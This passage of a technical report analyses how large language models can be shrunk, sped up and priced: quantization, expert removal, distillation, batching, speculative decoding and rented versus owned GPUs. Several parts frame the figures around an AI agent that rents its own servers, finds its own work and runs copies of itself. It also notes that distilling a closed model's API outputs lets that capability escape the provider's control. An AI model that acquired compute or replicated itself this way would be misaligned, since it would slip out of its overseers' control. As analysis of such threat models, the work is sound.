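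Kim's own method avoids most of this loss. Many methods choose their rounding using short passages of web text. Kim instead used recordings of the original model working as an agent, and judged the rounding only by the tokens the model itself had written, ignoring the long files and tool results it had read. The resulting versions matched the original down to 2.5 bits per weight:

| Bits per weight | File size | DeepSWE tasks solved | Terminal Bench score | AIME score |
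|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.6 GB | 44 of 113 | 62.6 | 97.7% |
| 3.0 | 10.1 GB | 47 of 113 | 63.8 | 98.3% |
| 2.5 | 8.4 GB | 46 of 113 | 60.2 | 96.5% |
| 2.0 | 6.8 GB | 33 of 113 | 52.4 | 86.0% |

In Terminal Bench, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands. The 16-bit file also includes the parts that process images, which the smaller files leave out. The small gains at 3 bits could easily be due to chance, since each version attempted each DeepSWE task only once.

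In Unsloth's tests of other versions of the same model, none at 3 bits or below solved more than 72% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. Some of the gap may come from the test set-up, because Unsloth used different agent software and allowed more attempts. But each set of tests compared the quantized versions with the original under the same conditions, so the choice of calibration data probably matters a lot. That choice also involves trade-offs. When Kim tuned an early 2-bit version on coding sessions alone, it scored only 77.3% on AIME, and adding general material raised this to 86.0%.

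So far the result covers only one model, with one kind of agent software. If it holds more widely, an agent that once needed a data-centre GPU or several gaming cards could run on a single 16 GB card, although a long context would still need more memory.

### Bonsai 27B and other extreme cases

Bonsai 27B, which the company Prism ML released in July 2026 and based on Qwen3.6-27B, goes further. Each of its language weights is −1, 0 or 1, and every 128 weights share a 16-bit scale. A choice among three values takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and the scale adds 16 ÷ 128 = 0.125 bits, for a total of about 1.71 bits per weight. The whole model takes up 5.9 GB.

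That is the basis for the claim that Bonsai fits in about 6 GB. But current software stores each three-way choice in 2 bits, so the model takes 7.2 GB. prism-ml measured total memory use at 14.7 GB with a context of 100,000 tokens, or 10.1 GB with the cache also quantized to 4 bits. The ternary model therefore fits on many laptops, but not on a device with only 6 GB.

Over 15 tests, Bonsai averaged 80.5, against 85.1 for the original and 72.7 for the conventional "2-bit" version, which takes 9.4 GB. It kept almost all of the original's mathematical ability but lost more in areas an agent relies on. Its score for following instructions fell from 78.5 to 71.8, and its score on the customer service test that Jang and colleagues used fell from 82.9 to 73.6. Prism ML says that long coding tasks with many files are not yet a strength of the model. A version with 1-bit weights takes 3.9 GB, small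 enough for a recent iPhone, and averages 76.1.

The conventional "2-bit" version scored 88.9% on a general knowledge exam, compared with 93.4% for the original, but on the 2026 AIME problems its score fell from 93.3% to 57.5%. Someone who tried it with a few factual questions would probably not notice much difference.

At about 1 bit, conventional quantization can make a small model useless as an agent. In Unsloth's tests, such versions of Qwen3.8-27B often repeated themselves, returned nothing or failed to call tools, and Unsloth advised against using them for agents. But in November 2026, it reported that a 1-bit version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made with a newer method, solved 65.8% of the DeepSWE tasks. How far a model can be quantized and still work as an agent therefore depends on the model and the method, and that limit is still changing.

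### Large models that already use 4 bits

These savings are largest for models whose developers release them at 16 bits. Qwen3.8-27B shrinks from about 55 GB to less than 10 GB with little measured loss. Kimi K3 can't shrink as much because Moonshot AI trained it for 4-bit weights, and the released file already includes most of the saving from 16 bits. Halving that file would mean storing the weights at about 2 bits, where losses are much harder to avoid.

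Unsloth's 861 GB "2-bit" version of K3 averages about 2.5 bits per weight. Unsloth reports its accuracy as 90%, meaning that its most likely next token matched the original model's 90% of the time. The 594 GB version matched 79% of the time. Neither figure is a task score, and many of the mismatches may be harmless, such as a choice between two words with the same meaning, so the figures don't measure how well either version would complete a long task.

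The rounding method matters here too. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It was 1.46 for the original K3 and 2.58 for Unsloth's 594 GB version, but 54.56 for another publisher's 619 GB version.

Even at 2 bits, K3 would need 28 of the largest gaming cards. The saving is more useful to people who rent, because the model would fit on one eight-GPU H200 server instead of two. The smallest version could just about fit on a server with eight of the older H100s.

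DeepSeek V4 Flash is similar to K3. According to Atomic Chat's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF*, the model has 284 billion parameters, and 96% of them are in experts that DeepSeek already stores at 4.25 bits. Atomic Chat's versions range from 162 GB for the original weights down to 70 GB. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that quantization will shrink the largest open models fourfold, because that saving is relative to a 16-bit size that their users never have to download.

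### Removing experts

Deleting some of its experts can also shrink a mixture-of-experts model. The usual approach is to run sample text through the model and see which experts contribute least. *REAP the Experts* (2025) scores each expert on the tokens the router sends to it. For each token, it multiplies the size of the expert's output by the weight the router gives that expert, then averages the results. It deletes the lowest-scoring experts without retraining the model, and the router chooses among the rest.

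Some methods merge similar experts instead. According to *REAP the Experts*, this does more harm because the router can no longer control the merged experts separately. If two experts do different things, the mix the model needs can change from token to token, so no single average can replace them in every case.

REAP's developers removed half the experts from Kimi K2 and from a large Qwen coding model and reported almost no loss on writing code and calling tools. If the same were possible with K3, its file would shrink to about 840 GB without further rounding, close to the size of the "2-bit" version. A version of K3 in *Kimi K3 GGUF* leaves out 64 of the 896 experts in each layer to bring an already heavily quantized model under 512 GiB, the memory of the largest Mac Studio. The change in quality was too small to distinguish from chance, but this is much more limited evidence because only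 7% of the experts were removed.

The sample text determines what the model loses. If the text is all code, an expert that the model needs for Thai or medicine may look useless, and the software will delete it. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) lists several methods that keep only the experts for a chosen field. This could suit an agent with one narrow job. An agent that has to find its own work, deal with customers and repair its own servers needs to keep more of its experts.

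### Distilling a smaller model

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The student can learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, or from text the teacher has written. Unlike quantization, distillation produces a new model with fewer parameters, which its developer can then quantize to save more memory.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. On the 2024 AIME math problems, R1 scored 79.8%. The smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, a small loss for a model a twentieth of the size. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. On programming problems, the gap between R1 and the 32-billion-parameter model was slightly wider, with R1 scoring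 65.9% and the smaller model 57.2%.

Distilled models do best on the kind of material they trained on, and they can store fewer facts than their teachers. Distillation also costs more than quantization because it requires a training run and, usually, a large amount of text from the teacher. If the only goal is to use less memory, quantizing a larger model is often the better choice. Lee (2025) found that quantized models generally did better than smaller 16-bit models, although the quantized models often had trouble following instructions. The smaller models in that comparison sometimes lost a lot of accuracy at 4 bits, while those with about 70 billion parameters held steady.

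Distillation can put some of a closed model's ability on hardware its developer doesn't control. Anyone with API access can collect the model's answers and train another model on them, though this usually breaches the provider's terms. The provider can close the account, but it can't take back the answers or shut down the new model.

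## How fast a model runs, and why serving many users at once is cheaper

Once a model is in memory, its speed depends largely on how many tokens the machine can process each time it reads the weights. A GPU can process many of a prompt's tokens together because the full prompt is available from the start, but the model has to finish each token of its answer before starting the next.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

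To read a prompt, a phase called prefill, the GPU loads each layer's weights and applies them to hundreds or thousands of tokens at once. Each weight takes about two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a long prompt keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, and their speed limits how fast the GPU can process the prompt.

During decode, when the model writes its output, the GPU has to load the weights again for every token. It does two operations with each weight, which takes much less time than loading it, so memory speed limits how fast the model writes.

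Bartlett (2026), in *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, measured reading and writing speeds on an RTX 3090, a 2020 gaming card with 24 GB of memory. A 27-billion-parameter model stored at about 4 bits per parameter read a prompt at 1,540 tokens per second and wrote its answer at 44. The card did less than 3% as much arithmetic per second while writing as while reading.

### The speed limit for a single answer

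The fastest a model can write one answer, without any tricks, is:

*tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so it has to read almost its whole file each time. A mixture-of-experts model reads only its active parameters.

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, which would take up 52 GB at 4 bits each. Each token requires reading more than that because Moonshot AI left the attention layers, the output layer and the shared experts at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. Every token uses all of these parts. Based on AMD's breakdown of the released file, they total about 111 GB, and the 16 experts that the router picks in each layer add about 26 GB, for a total of roughly 137 GB per token.

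| Where the weights are | Bandwidth | Limit at 52 GB per token | Limit at 137 GB per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B300 GPUs | 64 TB/s | 1,200 tokens per second | 470 tokens per second |
| Memory as fast as a large Mac Studio's | 800 GB/s | 15 tokens per second | 6 tokens per second |
| Fast solid-state drive | 10 GB/s | One token every 5 seconds | One token every 14 seconds |

Machines that split each layer can add their bandwidths together, because they all read at the same time. Four Mac Studios would have a limit of about 23 tokens per second, which is consistent with the 14.7 that MindStudio reported for a cluster. If each machine held different layers, they would read in turn, and the limit would stay at 6.

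The context cache also adds to the data read for each new token. In the earlier 32-billion-parameter example, a text of 32,000 tokens adds 8.4 GB to about 17 GB of weights, which cuts the maximum speed by a third. K3's compact cache adds only about 2 GB to 137 GB at 142,000 tokens, so it barely affects speed.

### Why measured speeds fall short

A dense model on one card runs fairly close to its bandwidth limit. The RTX 3090 has a bandwidth of 936 GB per second and Bartlett's model file is 17.1 GB, so the formula gives 55 tokens per second. The measured speed was 44, about 80% of that. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, similarly assumes that GPUs sustain about 75% of their advertised bandwidth.

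Sparse models fall further short of the limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses about 3.6 billion parameters per token, which would be 1.8 GB if all were stored at 4 bits, so an RTX 3090 should generate 520 tokens per second. Hetzscholdt (2026) measured 144 in *A six-year-old NVIDIA RTX 3090*. As with K3, the model reads more data than this estimate assumes because only the experts are stored at 4 bits. The other parts are at 16 bits, so each token needs about 3.7 GB. This lowers the limit to about 250 tokens per second and explains about 40% of the extra time per token.

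Much of the remaining gap probably arises because each operation is small. In *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) timed the parts of a 30-billion-parameter sparse model on an H100. The expert operations used less than half of the GPU's bandwidth, and the attention operations used less than a quarter.

When a model runs on several GPUs, communication between them adds to the time per token. In vLLM's test, K3 generated 111 tokens per second on eight GPUs, or one every 9 milliseconds, although reading the weights should take only about 2 milliseconds. Erdil puts the fixed delay for one exchange between H100s at 6.8 microseconds or more, so the 186 exchanges K3 needs per token would take at least 1.3 milliseconds. Starting each of the many small operations adds a few microseconds. These delays are why a second group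 of eight GPUs raised the speed to only 118 tokens per second.

Better software can remove some of these delays. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how the developers of another free program for running models raised K3's speed from 44 to 112.5 tokens per second. Faster exchanges between GPUs added 28 tokens per second, and merging small operations and avoiding unnecessary copying added another 20.

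### Sharing each reading among many requests

Batching means working on several requests at once, so that the GPU reads a weight once and uses it for a token from each of them. In a dense model, the first few hundred requests can share the weights almost for free. The limit comes when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which Erdil calculates as:

*critical batch size = bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)*

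An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations and read 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second, so with 16-bit weights it can serve about 300 requests at once before computation takes longer than reading the weights. An operator with 300 simultaneous users can therefore produce almost 300 times as many tokens on the same GPU as one with a single user. In practice the gain is smaller, because the GPU must also read a separate cache for each request.

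Sparse models need more simultaneous requests before they benefit much from batching, because different tokens use different experts. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per layer for each token, or one in 56. Two requests will mostly use different experts, so the GPU reads nearly twice as many as it would for one request. With 56 requests, each expert gets one token on average. If experts were chosen at random, some would get several tokens and about 36% would get none, so the GPU would still read about 64% of the experts to produce 56 tokens.

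The share of experts read for a batch of *b* requests is 1 − (55/56)^*b*. The table combines this share with K3's file sizes and with speeds from Openzeka's *kimi k3 dgx b300 inference benchmark* (2026), a hardware distributor's test of the model on one eight-GPU server.

| Requests at once | Experts read (calculated) | GB read per token (calculated) | Total tokens per second (measured) | Tokens per second for each request |
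|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 137 | 101 | 101 |
| 4 | 7% | 53 | 293 | 73 |
| 16 | 25% | 30 | 703 | 44 |
| 32 | 44% | 23 | 1,126 | 35 |
| 64 | 68% | 17 | 1,759 | 27 |

Most of the early saving comes from the 111 GB that every token uses, because all the requests can share it from the start. The amount of expert weights read per token falls much more slowly, from 26 GB with one request to 23 GB with 16 requests and 16 GB with 56 requests. It drops below 2 GB only with more than about 720 requests. The measured gains are larger than the calculated ones, mainly because the requests also share the fixed delays.

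Some experts are used more often than others, according to *SlimWise* (2026). The number of experts a batch needs therefore grows more slowly with batch size than it would if experts were chosen at random, but it still grows. In *XShare*'s (2026) measurements, a batch of 32 used 62% of the experts and a batch of 64 used 95%.

Even when a batch uses every expert, each expert may have too little work to keep the arithmetic units busy. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) found that with 821 tokens in a batch, most experts of a Qwen model received fewer than 200, while an A100 GPU needs roughly 256 to 512 per expert to work efficiently. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) estimates that sparse models need thousands of simultaneous requests before arithmetic becomes the limit. Only a large provider has that many, so large providers have a greater advantage with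 sparse models than with dense ones. However, each user's answer arrives more slowly as the batch grows.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

With only one user, a system can't share each read of the model's weights across several users' requests, but speculative decoding lets it use one read for several tokens of the same answer. A smaller draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together, much as it would read a prompt. The large model keeps only the guesses before the first one it rejects, so the quality of the answer stays the same.

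| Model and hardware | Tokens per second without guessing | With guessing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 on eight GPUs | 111 | 331 | vLLM |
| K3 | 112.5 | 423 | LMSYS |
| K3 on eight GPUs, short test | 101 | 188 | Openzeka |
| Qwen3.6-27B on an RTX 3090 | 38 | 61–64 | Bartlett |
| Qwen3.5-27B on an RTX 3090 | 34 | 83–93 | Bartlett |

The gain depends on how predictable the text is and on how well the draft model suits the large one. vLLM measured 4.7 tokens per pass on coding but 2.6 on creative writing, and the threefold speed-up in the table comes from predictable text. Bartlett cites a test in which a poorly suited draft model made the large model slower. Bartlett used a built-in guesser for the first Qwen model and a separately trained one for the second.

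Researchers had expected sparse models serving one user to gain little from checking several guessed tokens at once, because each token might need different experts. Ranjan and colleagues tested ten sparse models and found that many of the newer ones gained most when serving one request or very few. Neighbouring tokens in an answer shared 20% to 45% of their experts. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model read 2.4 times as many experts to check four tokens as it did for one, compared with 3.6 times if the experts had been chosen at random.

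Speculative decoding helps less in large batches, because the extra tokens compete with other users' requests. In Openzeka's test, it made no difference with 16 requests, and with 64 it cut the speed of each answer from 27 to 11 tokens per second. LMSYS reduced this slowdown by checking only the guesses that were likely to be right. Speculative decoding therefore narrows the gap between a lone user and a large provider. Without it, the server's total output with 64 requests was 17 times its output with one, but only about nine times the output of a lone user with speculative decoding switched on.

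### How many agents need to share a server

An agent that rents a server pays the same however many requests it sends at once, so it could lower its cost per token by running copies of itself. On Openzeka's figures without speculative decoding, four simultaneous requests cut the cost per token to about a third of what it is with one request, 16 cut it to about a seventh, and 64 to about a seventeenth. Compared with a single request that uses speculative decoding, 16 requests cut it only to about a quarter.

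These figures come from prompts and answers of 128 tokens each, but agents work with much longer texts. In SemiAnalysis' replay of coding sessions, a B300 server's total output stopped rising at about eight sessions because the caches filled its memory. Running eight copies could probably cut the cost per token to between a third and a seventh of the cost for one agent without guessing. Larger savings would need shorter texts or more machines. There can be more copies than simultaneous requests, because an agent sends no requests while it waits for a program or website, although its cache still needs space.

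For work like this, a very large system may not be much more efficient than a well-used server. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) compared GPUs on coding sessions in which each user received 50 tokens per second. Each GPU in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack processed 8,047 tokens per second, only 32% more than a B300. Both figures appear to include text the model read, so they aren't comparable with Openzeka's, and the B300 result may come from several servers working together. The comparison suggests that an agent loses much more efficiency by leaving a server mostly idle than by using a server instead of a rack.

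### Keeping weights in ordinary memory or on a disk

An operator without enough GPU memory can keep some weights in the computer's ordinary memory, a method called offloading. *Does faster RAM make local LLMs faster?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the speed of ordinary memory hardly matters while the whole model is on the GPU but becomes important once part of it is offloaded. The free program llama.cpp can put the experts in ordinary memory and leave the rest on the GPU. This suits sparse models because each token needs only a few experts.

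Four 32 GB gaming cards could hold the 111 GB of K3 that every token uses, and a server with 1.5 TB of ordinary memory could hold the experts. For each token, reading the 111 GB one card at a time at 1.8 TB per second would take 62 milliseconds. Reading 26 GB of experts from the server's memory at a realistic 500 GB per second would take another 52 milliseconds. The limit would be about nine tokens per second, and the real speed would be lower.

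A disk can hold the experts too. Stevens (2026), in *A 150B MoE on a Developer Laptop*, ran a 150-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, with some experts removed, on a laptop with 61 GB of memory. The model file was 84.7 GB, so the software kept only the parts that every token uses and the most frequently needed experts in memory, and fetched the other experts from the disk. The laptop generated 1.11 tokens per second. The disk accounted for less than 11 seconds of a three-minute run, so an infinitely fast disk would have raised the speed only to about 1.18 tokens per second. The main limit was the processor, which did all the arithmetic without a GPU.

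The disk matters much more when memory can hold only a small part of the model. The same software's developers report that one machine took 24 seconds per token while it waited for data from the disk.

An agent running K3 from a disk would also be slow to read new text. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze et al., 2026) studied an engineer's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over ten weeks. In a typical step, the model read about 800 new tokens and wrote about 390. Together, 800 tokens would use almost all of K3's experts, and loading those from a 10 GB/s disk would take about two and a half minutes. Writing 390 tokens would take another 17 minutes, even with the parts every token needs already in memory. A 150-step job would take about two days.

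### How long an agent's task takes

At 10 tokens per second, writing five million tokens would take almost six days. But when people say an agent used five million tokens, they usually count the text it read, most of which is the same text repeated. In the sessions that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, 94.8% of the tokens were earlier text that the model reused from its cache, 4.9% were new input, and the model wrote only 0.4%.

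With that mix, a task of five million tokens includes about 4.74 million reused tokens, 244,000 new ones and 18,000 written ones. The table assumes that the model reads 20 times as fast as it writes, which is between the ratios for MindStudio's Mac cluster (16) and Bartlett's gaming card (35).

| Writing speed (tokens per second) | Time if the model wrote all 5 million tokens | Time for the task without a cache | Time for the task with a cache |
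|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 days | 7.4 hours | 51 minutes |
| 100 | 14 hours | 45 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1.4 hours | 4.5 minutes | 30 seconds |

The cache makes the task about nine times as fast, so an agent can lose more time to a full cache than to a moderately slow GPU. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that the share of text agents can reuse varies widely and reaches 99% in some cases. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compared Claude with a model that a company ran on its own machines. The cache supplied 99.3% of the input for Claude and 86.4% for the company's model. With 86.4% of its input cached, the 51-minute task in the table would take almost an hour and a half.

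Cached text also takes some time to use, because the model reads it again for every token it writes. In the engineer's records, the cached text per step grew about fivefold over a session, because each new task began with the text of earlier ones. An agent that didn't need the earlier text could avoid much of this growth by starting each task with an empty context.

A model that reasons at length may write far more than 0.4% of its tokens. If it wrote ten times as much in the same task, the writing alone would take five hours at 10 tokens per second, or half an hour at 100.

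No K3 test in the speculative decoding table reached 1,000 tokens per second for a single answer. Several copies of the model could reach that speed in total, but only on work that can be divided between them. At such speeds, an agent may spend more time waiting for its tools than for the model. If each of 150 tool calls took ten seconds, the calls would add 25 minutes, however fast the GPUs were.

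## What tokens, rented GPUs and owned machines cost

Anyone who knows a machine's hourly cost and its speed can work out what its tokens cost:

*dollars per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000*

A graphics card that generates 50 tokens per second produces 180,000 tokens an hour, since an hour has 3,600 seconds. If the card costs 10 cents an hour, a million tokens cost about 56 cents. For a renter, the hourly cost is the rent. For an owner, it is the purchase price divided by the number of hours the machine will run, plus the hourly cost of electricity and upkeep.

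### A busy server and a nearly idle one

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, calculated this cost for a server with eight B300 GPUs. They put the total for buying, powering, cooling and maintaining it over five years at $1.013 million, or $0.00633 per second. That comes to $22.79 an hour, or about $23. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model, the server generated 44,400 tokens per second, so the cost per million tokens was:

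22.79 ÷ (44,400 × 3,600) × 1,000,000 = $0.14

The API price for the same model in late May 2026 was $3.60, about 25 times as much.

Suppose the server generates only one answer at a time, at 100 tokens per second, roughly its speed with Kimi K3. The hourly cost hardly changes, but a million tokens cost 22.79 ÷ (100 × 3,600) × 1,000,000 = $63. That is more than 400 times the cost on the busy server and 17 times the API price. Most of the difference comes from batching, which lets many requests share each read of the weights.

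The low figure is based on a server running at full load day and night for five years. The table shows the share of full load at which the owner's cost would match the API price.

| Model | Cost per million tokens on the server | API price | Load needed to match the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (mixture of experts) | $0.142 | $3.60 | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (dense) | $0.181 | $3.60 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B (mixture of experts) | $0.162 | $2.15 | 8% |
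| Gemma 4 26B (mixture of experts) | $0.067 | $0.30 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | $0.196 | $0.52 | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B (dense) | $0.192 | $0.37 | 52% |

The three dense models are close in size and cost almost the same to run, yet their API prices differ nearly tenfold. So the 25-fold gap for Qwen3.5-397B reflects providers' pricing of that model as well as an owner's savings. Wani and colleagues work for Lenovo, which sells servers. Their workload consisted of test questions, which are mostly short. With an agent's long records, the server could handle fewer requests at once, so each token would cost more.

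### Why an earlier study found that owning pays off slowly

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long a company would have to run its own model before the savings on API fees covered the price of the hardware. For Kimi K2, it assumes 16 A100s, an older data-centre GPU, at $15,000 each, or $240,000 in total. This hardware would pay for itself in 8.7 months if the company would otherwise have used Claude Opus 4, at $75 per million output tokens, but would take 69.3 months, almost six years, if the alternative was GPT-5, at $10.

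The two studies imply nearly the same hourly cost. Pan and colleagues assumed that the company used its machine only during working hours, about 176 a month judging by their totals. Over five years, the purchase price is $22.73 per working hour, and electricity adds about $0.96. But they assumed a speed of only 800 tokens per second, so a million tokens would cost about $8.20, nearly 60 times the figure for Qwen3.5-397B.

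Running the A100s day and night would cut the cost to about $2.20 per million tokens. The B300 server would still be 16 times cheaper per token, because it costs 3.5 times as much per hour but generates 55 times as many tokens. Newer chips and the choice of model each explain part of the difference, since Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion active parameters and K2 has 32 billion.

The rest comes mainly from how many users the machine serves at once. Sixteen A100s can read about 32 TB per second, and K2 at 8 bits needs about 32 GB per token, so the theoretical limit for a single user is 1,000 tokens per second. Pan and colleagues assumed 800 tokens per second for the whole company, which leaves out nearly all the gain from batching.

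Their analysis was more favorable to gaming cards. It estimated that a $2,000 RTX 5090 running a 32-billion-parameter model at 200 tokens per second would pay for itself in about ten days to ten weeks. But with 8-bit weights, the card's memory is only fast enough to give one user about 56 tokens per second. Reaching 200 would require processing several requests at once, and the weights alone fill the card's 32 GB, leaving no room for the requests' caches.

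The study also assumed that the company bought two output tokens for every input token. Agents use far more input tokens than output tokens, so the break-even times don't directly apply to them.

### What hardware, rental and power cost

Rents for the same GPU vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists the H100 at $1.38 to $1.49 an hour from the cheapest small hosts in July 2026, and at $11.68 to $12.29 from the most expensive large clouds. Typical prices at specialised GPU clouds are nearer the bottom of that range. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that actual deals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53.

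Newer chips cost more, though bargains exist for them too. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which tracks the lowest offer for each type of GPU, showed a B300 at $3.51 in early September.

| Item | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top gaming card (RTX 5090, 32 GB) | $2,000 | September 2025 | Pan and colleagues |
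| Large-memory desktop (Mac Studio) | About $16,000 | Second half of 2026 | MindStudio |
| Server with eight B300s, including five years' power and upkeep | $1.013 million | August 2026 | Wani and colleagues |
| H100 from a large cloud | $11.68–12.29 an hour | July 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
| H100 from a small host | $1.38–1.49 an hour | July 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
| H100, actual deals | $2.74 an hour | October 2026 | EconoTimes |
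| B300, market price | $10.85 an hour | 28 November 2026 | EconoTimes |
| RTX 5090, lowest offer | $0.138 an hour | September 2026 | GPUTable |
| Electricity (assumed) | $0.15 per kWh | September 2025 | Pan and colleagues |

An operator who avoids the major clouds therefore usually pays less. At the lowest rates, eight H100s from small hosts cost about as much as one from a large cloud. Google lists a machine with eight H100s at $88.49 an hour. Eight B300s, which have 3.6 times as much memory, would cost $86.80 an hour at the market price. Customers of large clouds also pay for reliability, support and connections to other services, which some agents could do without.

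The lowest rental offers are a poor guide to the cost of running a large model. Many are for single GPUs, while a model such as K3 needs at least eight with fast links between them. Some providers can also take a cheap machine back at short notice. Owners' margins are thin too. An RTX 5090 at full load uses about 8.6 cents of electricity an hour, so an owner who rents it out for 13.8 cents an hour has about 5 cents left to pay for the card.

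Electricity makes up a much larger share of the cost of running a gaming card than of running a server. A server with eight B300s draws about 14 kW, which costs $2.10 an hour, or 9% of its total hourly cost. If an RTX 5090 cost $2,000 and ran constantly for five years, the purchase would come to 4.6 cents an hour and the electricity to about twice that. Doubling the purchase price would raise the total only from 13 cents an hour to 18.

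Owning a B300 server costs about a quarter as much per hour as renting one at the late-November price. After 16 months of continuous rental, a customer would have spent as much as an owner spends in five years. But the owner needs about a million dollars and has to keep the server busy, while a renter can stop paying when the work runs out. The owner also bears the risk that the server loses value as better chips appear. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. At that rate, a server bought five years from now would do four times as much computation per dollar as one bought today.

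### The memory shortage

Memory has become one of the scarcest parts of these machines. Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory, a fast type made mostly by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI says it was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. In December 2025, a Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the largest in 25 years.

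The same companies make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and demand for AI chips pushed up prices in all these industries. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of a common type of computer memory rose from $110 in May 2025 to $415 in December. Alderson expects computing shortages to worsen through 2026 and 2027, then ease once many new chip factories open in 2028.

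The shortage raises the cost of keeping part of a large model in ordinary memory, and K3's experts alone would take up about 1.4 TB. It also makes quantization more valuable, since halving the size of a model's file saves almost four times as much money at the December price as it did in May.

### What a million tokens of Kimi K3 cost

K3's API price in July 2026 was $15 per million output tokens, according to 快刀青衣's Chinese column on the cost of deploying the model, *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (2026). The table compares this price with the cost of running K3 on a server with eight B300s, at the speeds Openzeka measured. The server costs $22.79 an hour to own and $86.80 an hour to rent.

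| Requests at once | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million, owned | Cost per million, rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | $63 | $239 |
| 4 | 293 | $22 | $82 |
| 16 | 703 | $9 | $34 |
| 32 | 1,126 | $5.60 | $21 |
| 64 | 1,759 | $3.60 | $14 |

To match the API price, the owned server has to generate about 420 tokens per second, which takes seven or eight simultaneous requests. The rented server has to generate about 1,600, which takes more than 50. In SemiAnalysis' replay of coding sessions, a similar server reached its limit at about eight, so an agent renting at the market price would probably pay more per token than an API customer, even if it ran eight copies of itself. The rent alone would be about $63,000 a month.

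Speculative decoding helps an agent that runs only one copy. At the 331 tokens per second that vLLM reached with predictable text, a million tokens would cost $19 on the owned server and $73 on the rented one.

A cluster of four Mac Studios, at about $16,000 each, would cost roughly $1.50 an hour, including electricity, if used constantly for five years. The cluster is slow, at 14.7 tokens per second, but a million tokens would still cost only about $29, less than half the cost with a single stream on the owned server without speculative decoding.

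快刀青衣 estimates that the system Moonshot AI recommends, with 64 or more accelerators, would cost at least $2.4 million. The system's GPUs alone would draw nearly 45 kW, several times what a typical home can supply. 快刀青衣 advises small companies to use the API and expects this to cost them several hundred to several thousand dollars a month.

Small models, by contrast, are cheap to run even for one user. The lowest offer on GPUTable for an RTX 3090, the older gaming card that Bartlett tested, was 3.9 cents an hour. At Bartlett's 44 tokens per second with a 27-billion-parameter model, a million tokens would cost 25 cents. At ten times that rent, they would cost about $2.50, still less than the $3.60 API price for Qwen3.6-27B. Someone willing to use Gemma 4 31B instead could buy a million tokens for $0.37 without needing a card.

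API customers also pay for the text the model reads, which can make up most of an agent's bill. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers an agent that reads 25 tokens for every token it writes and gets 80% of its input at the lower price for cached text. For $300, Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model with a trillion parameters, could write about 25 million tokens. That is $12 per million, of which $4 is for output and the other two-thirds is for input. The same money would buy about five million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or $60 per million.

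### Yesterday's capability and today's best model

Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of capability fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and a more recent comparison suggests a similar pace. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens in 2025. By May 2026, K2.6 offered about the same overall capability, as measured by Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, for $4. At that rate, the price would fall by a factor of more than three each year.

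This is only one pair of models, and the cost of running them may have fallen less than the price. Epoch AI guesses that about half the price of OpenAI's GPT models is profit before other business costs, while K2.6 sells for roughly what it costs to run. If GPT-5 had the same profit margin, it cost about $5 per million tokens to run, compared with about $4 for K2.6. Most of the fall in price would then come from lower profits. An agent that runs its own model doesn't pay the developer's margin, so it would benefit much less from such a price cut.

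The best models, by contrast, often got cheaper with each new generation in the early years but have recently become more expensive. GPT-4o launched at between a sixth and a quarter of GPT-4's price, but GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost $30 per million output tokens, three times as much as GPT-5. In July, 快刀青衣 put the price of leading closed models comparable to K3 at about $50. Open models have become more expensive too. K3 costs almost four times as much per output token as K2.6.

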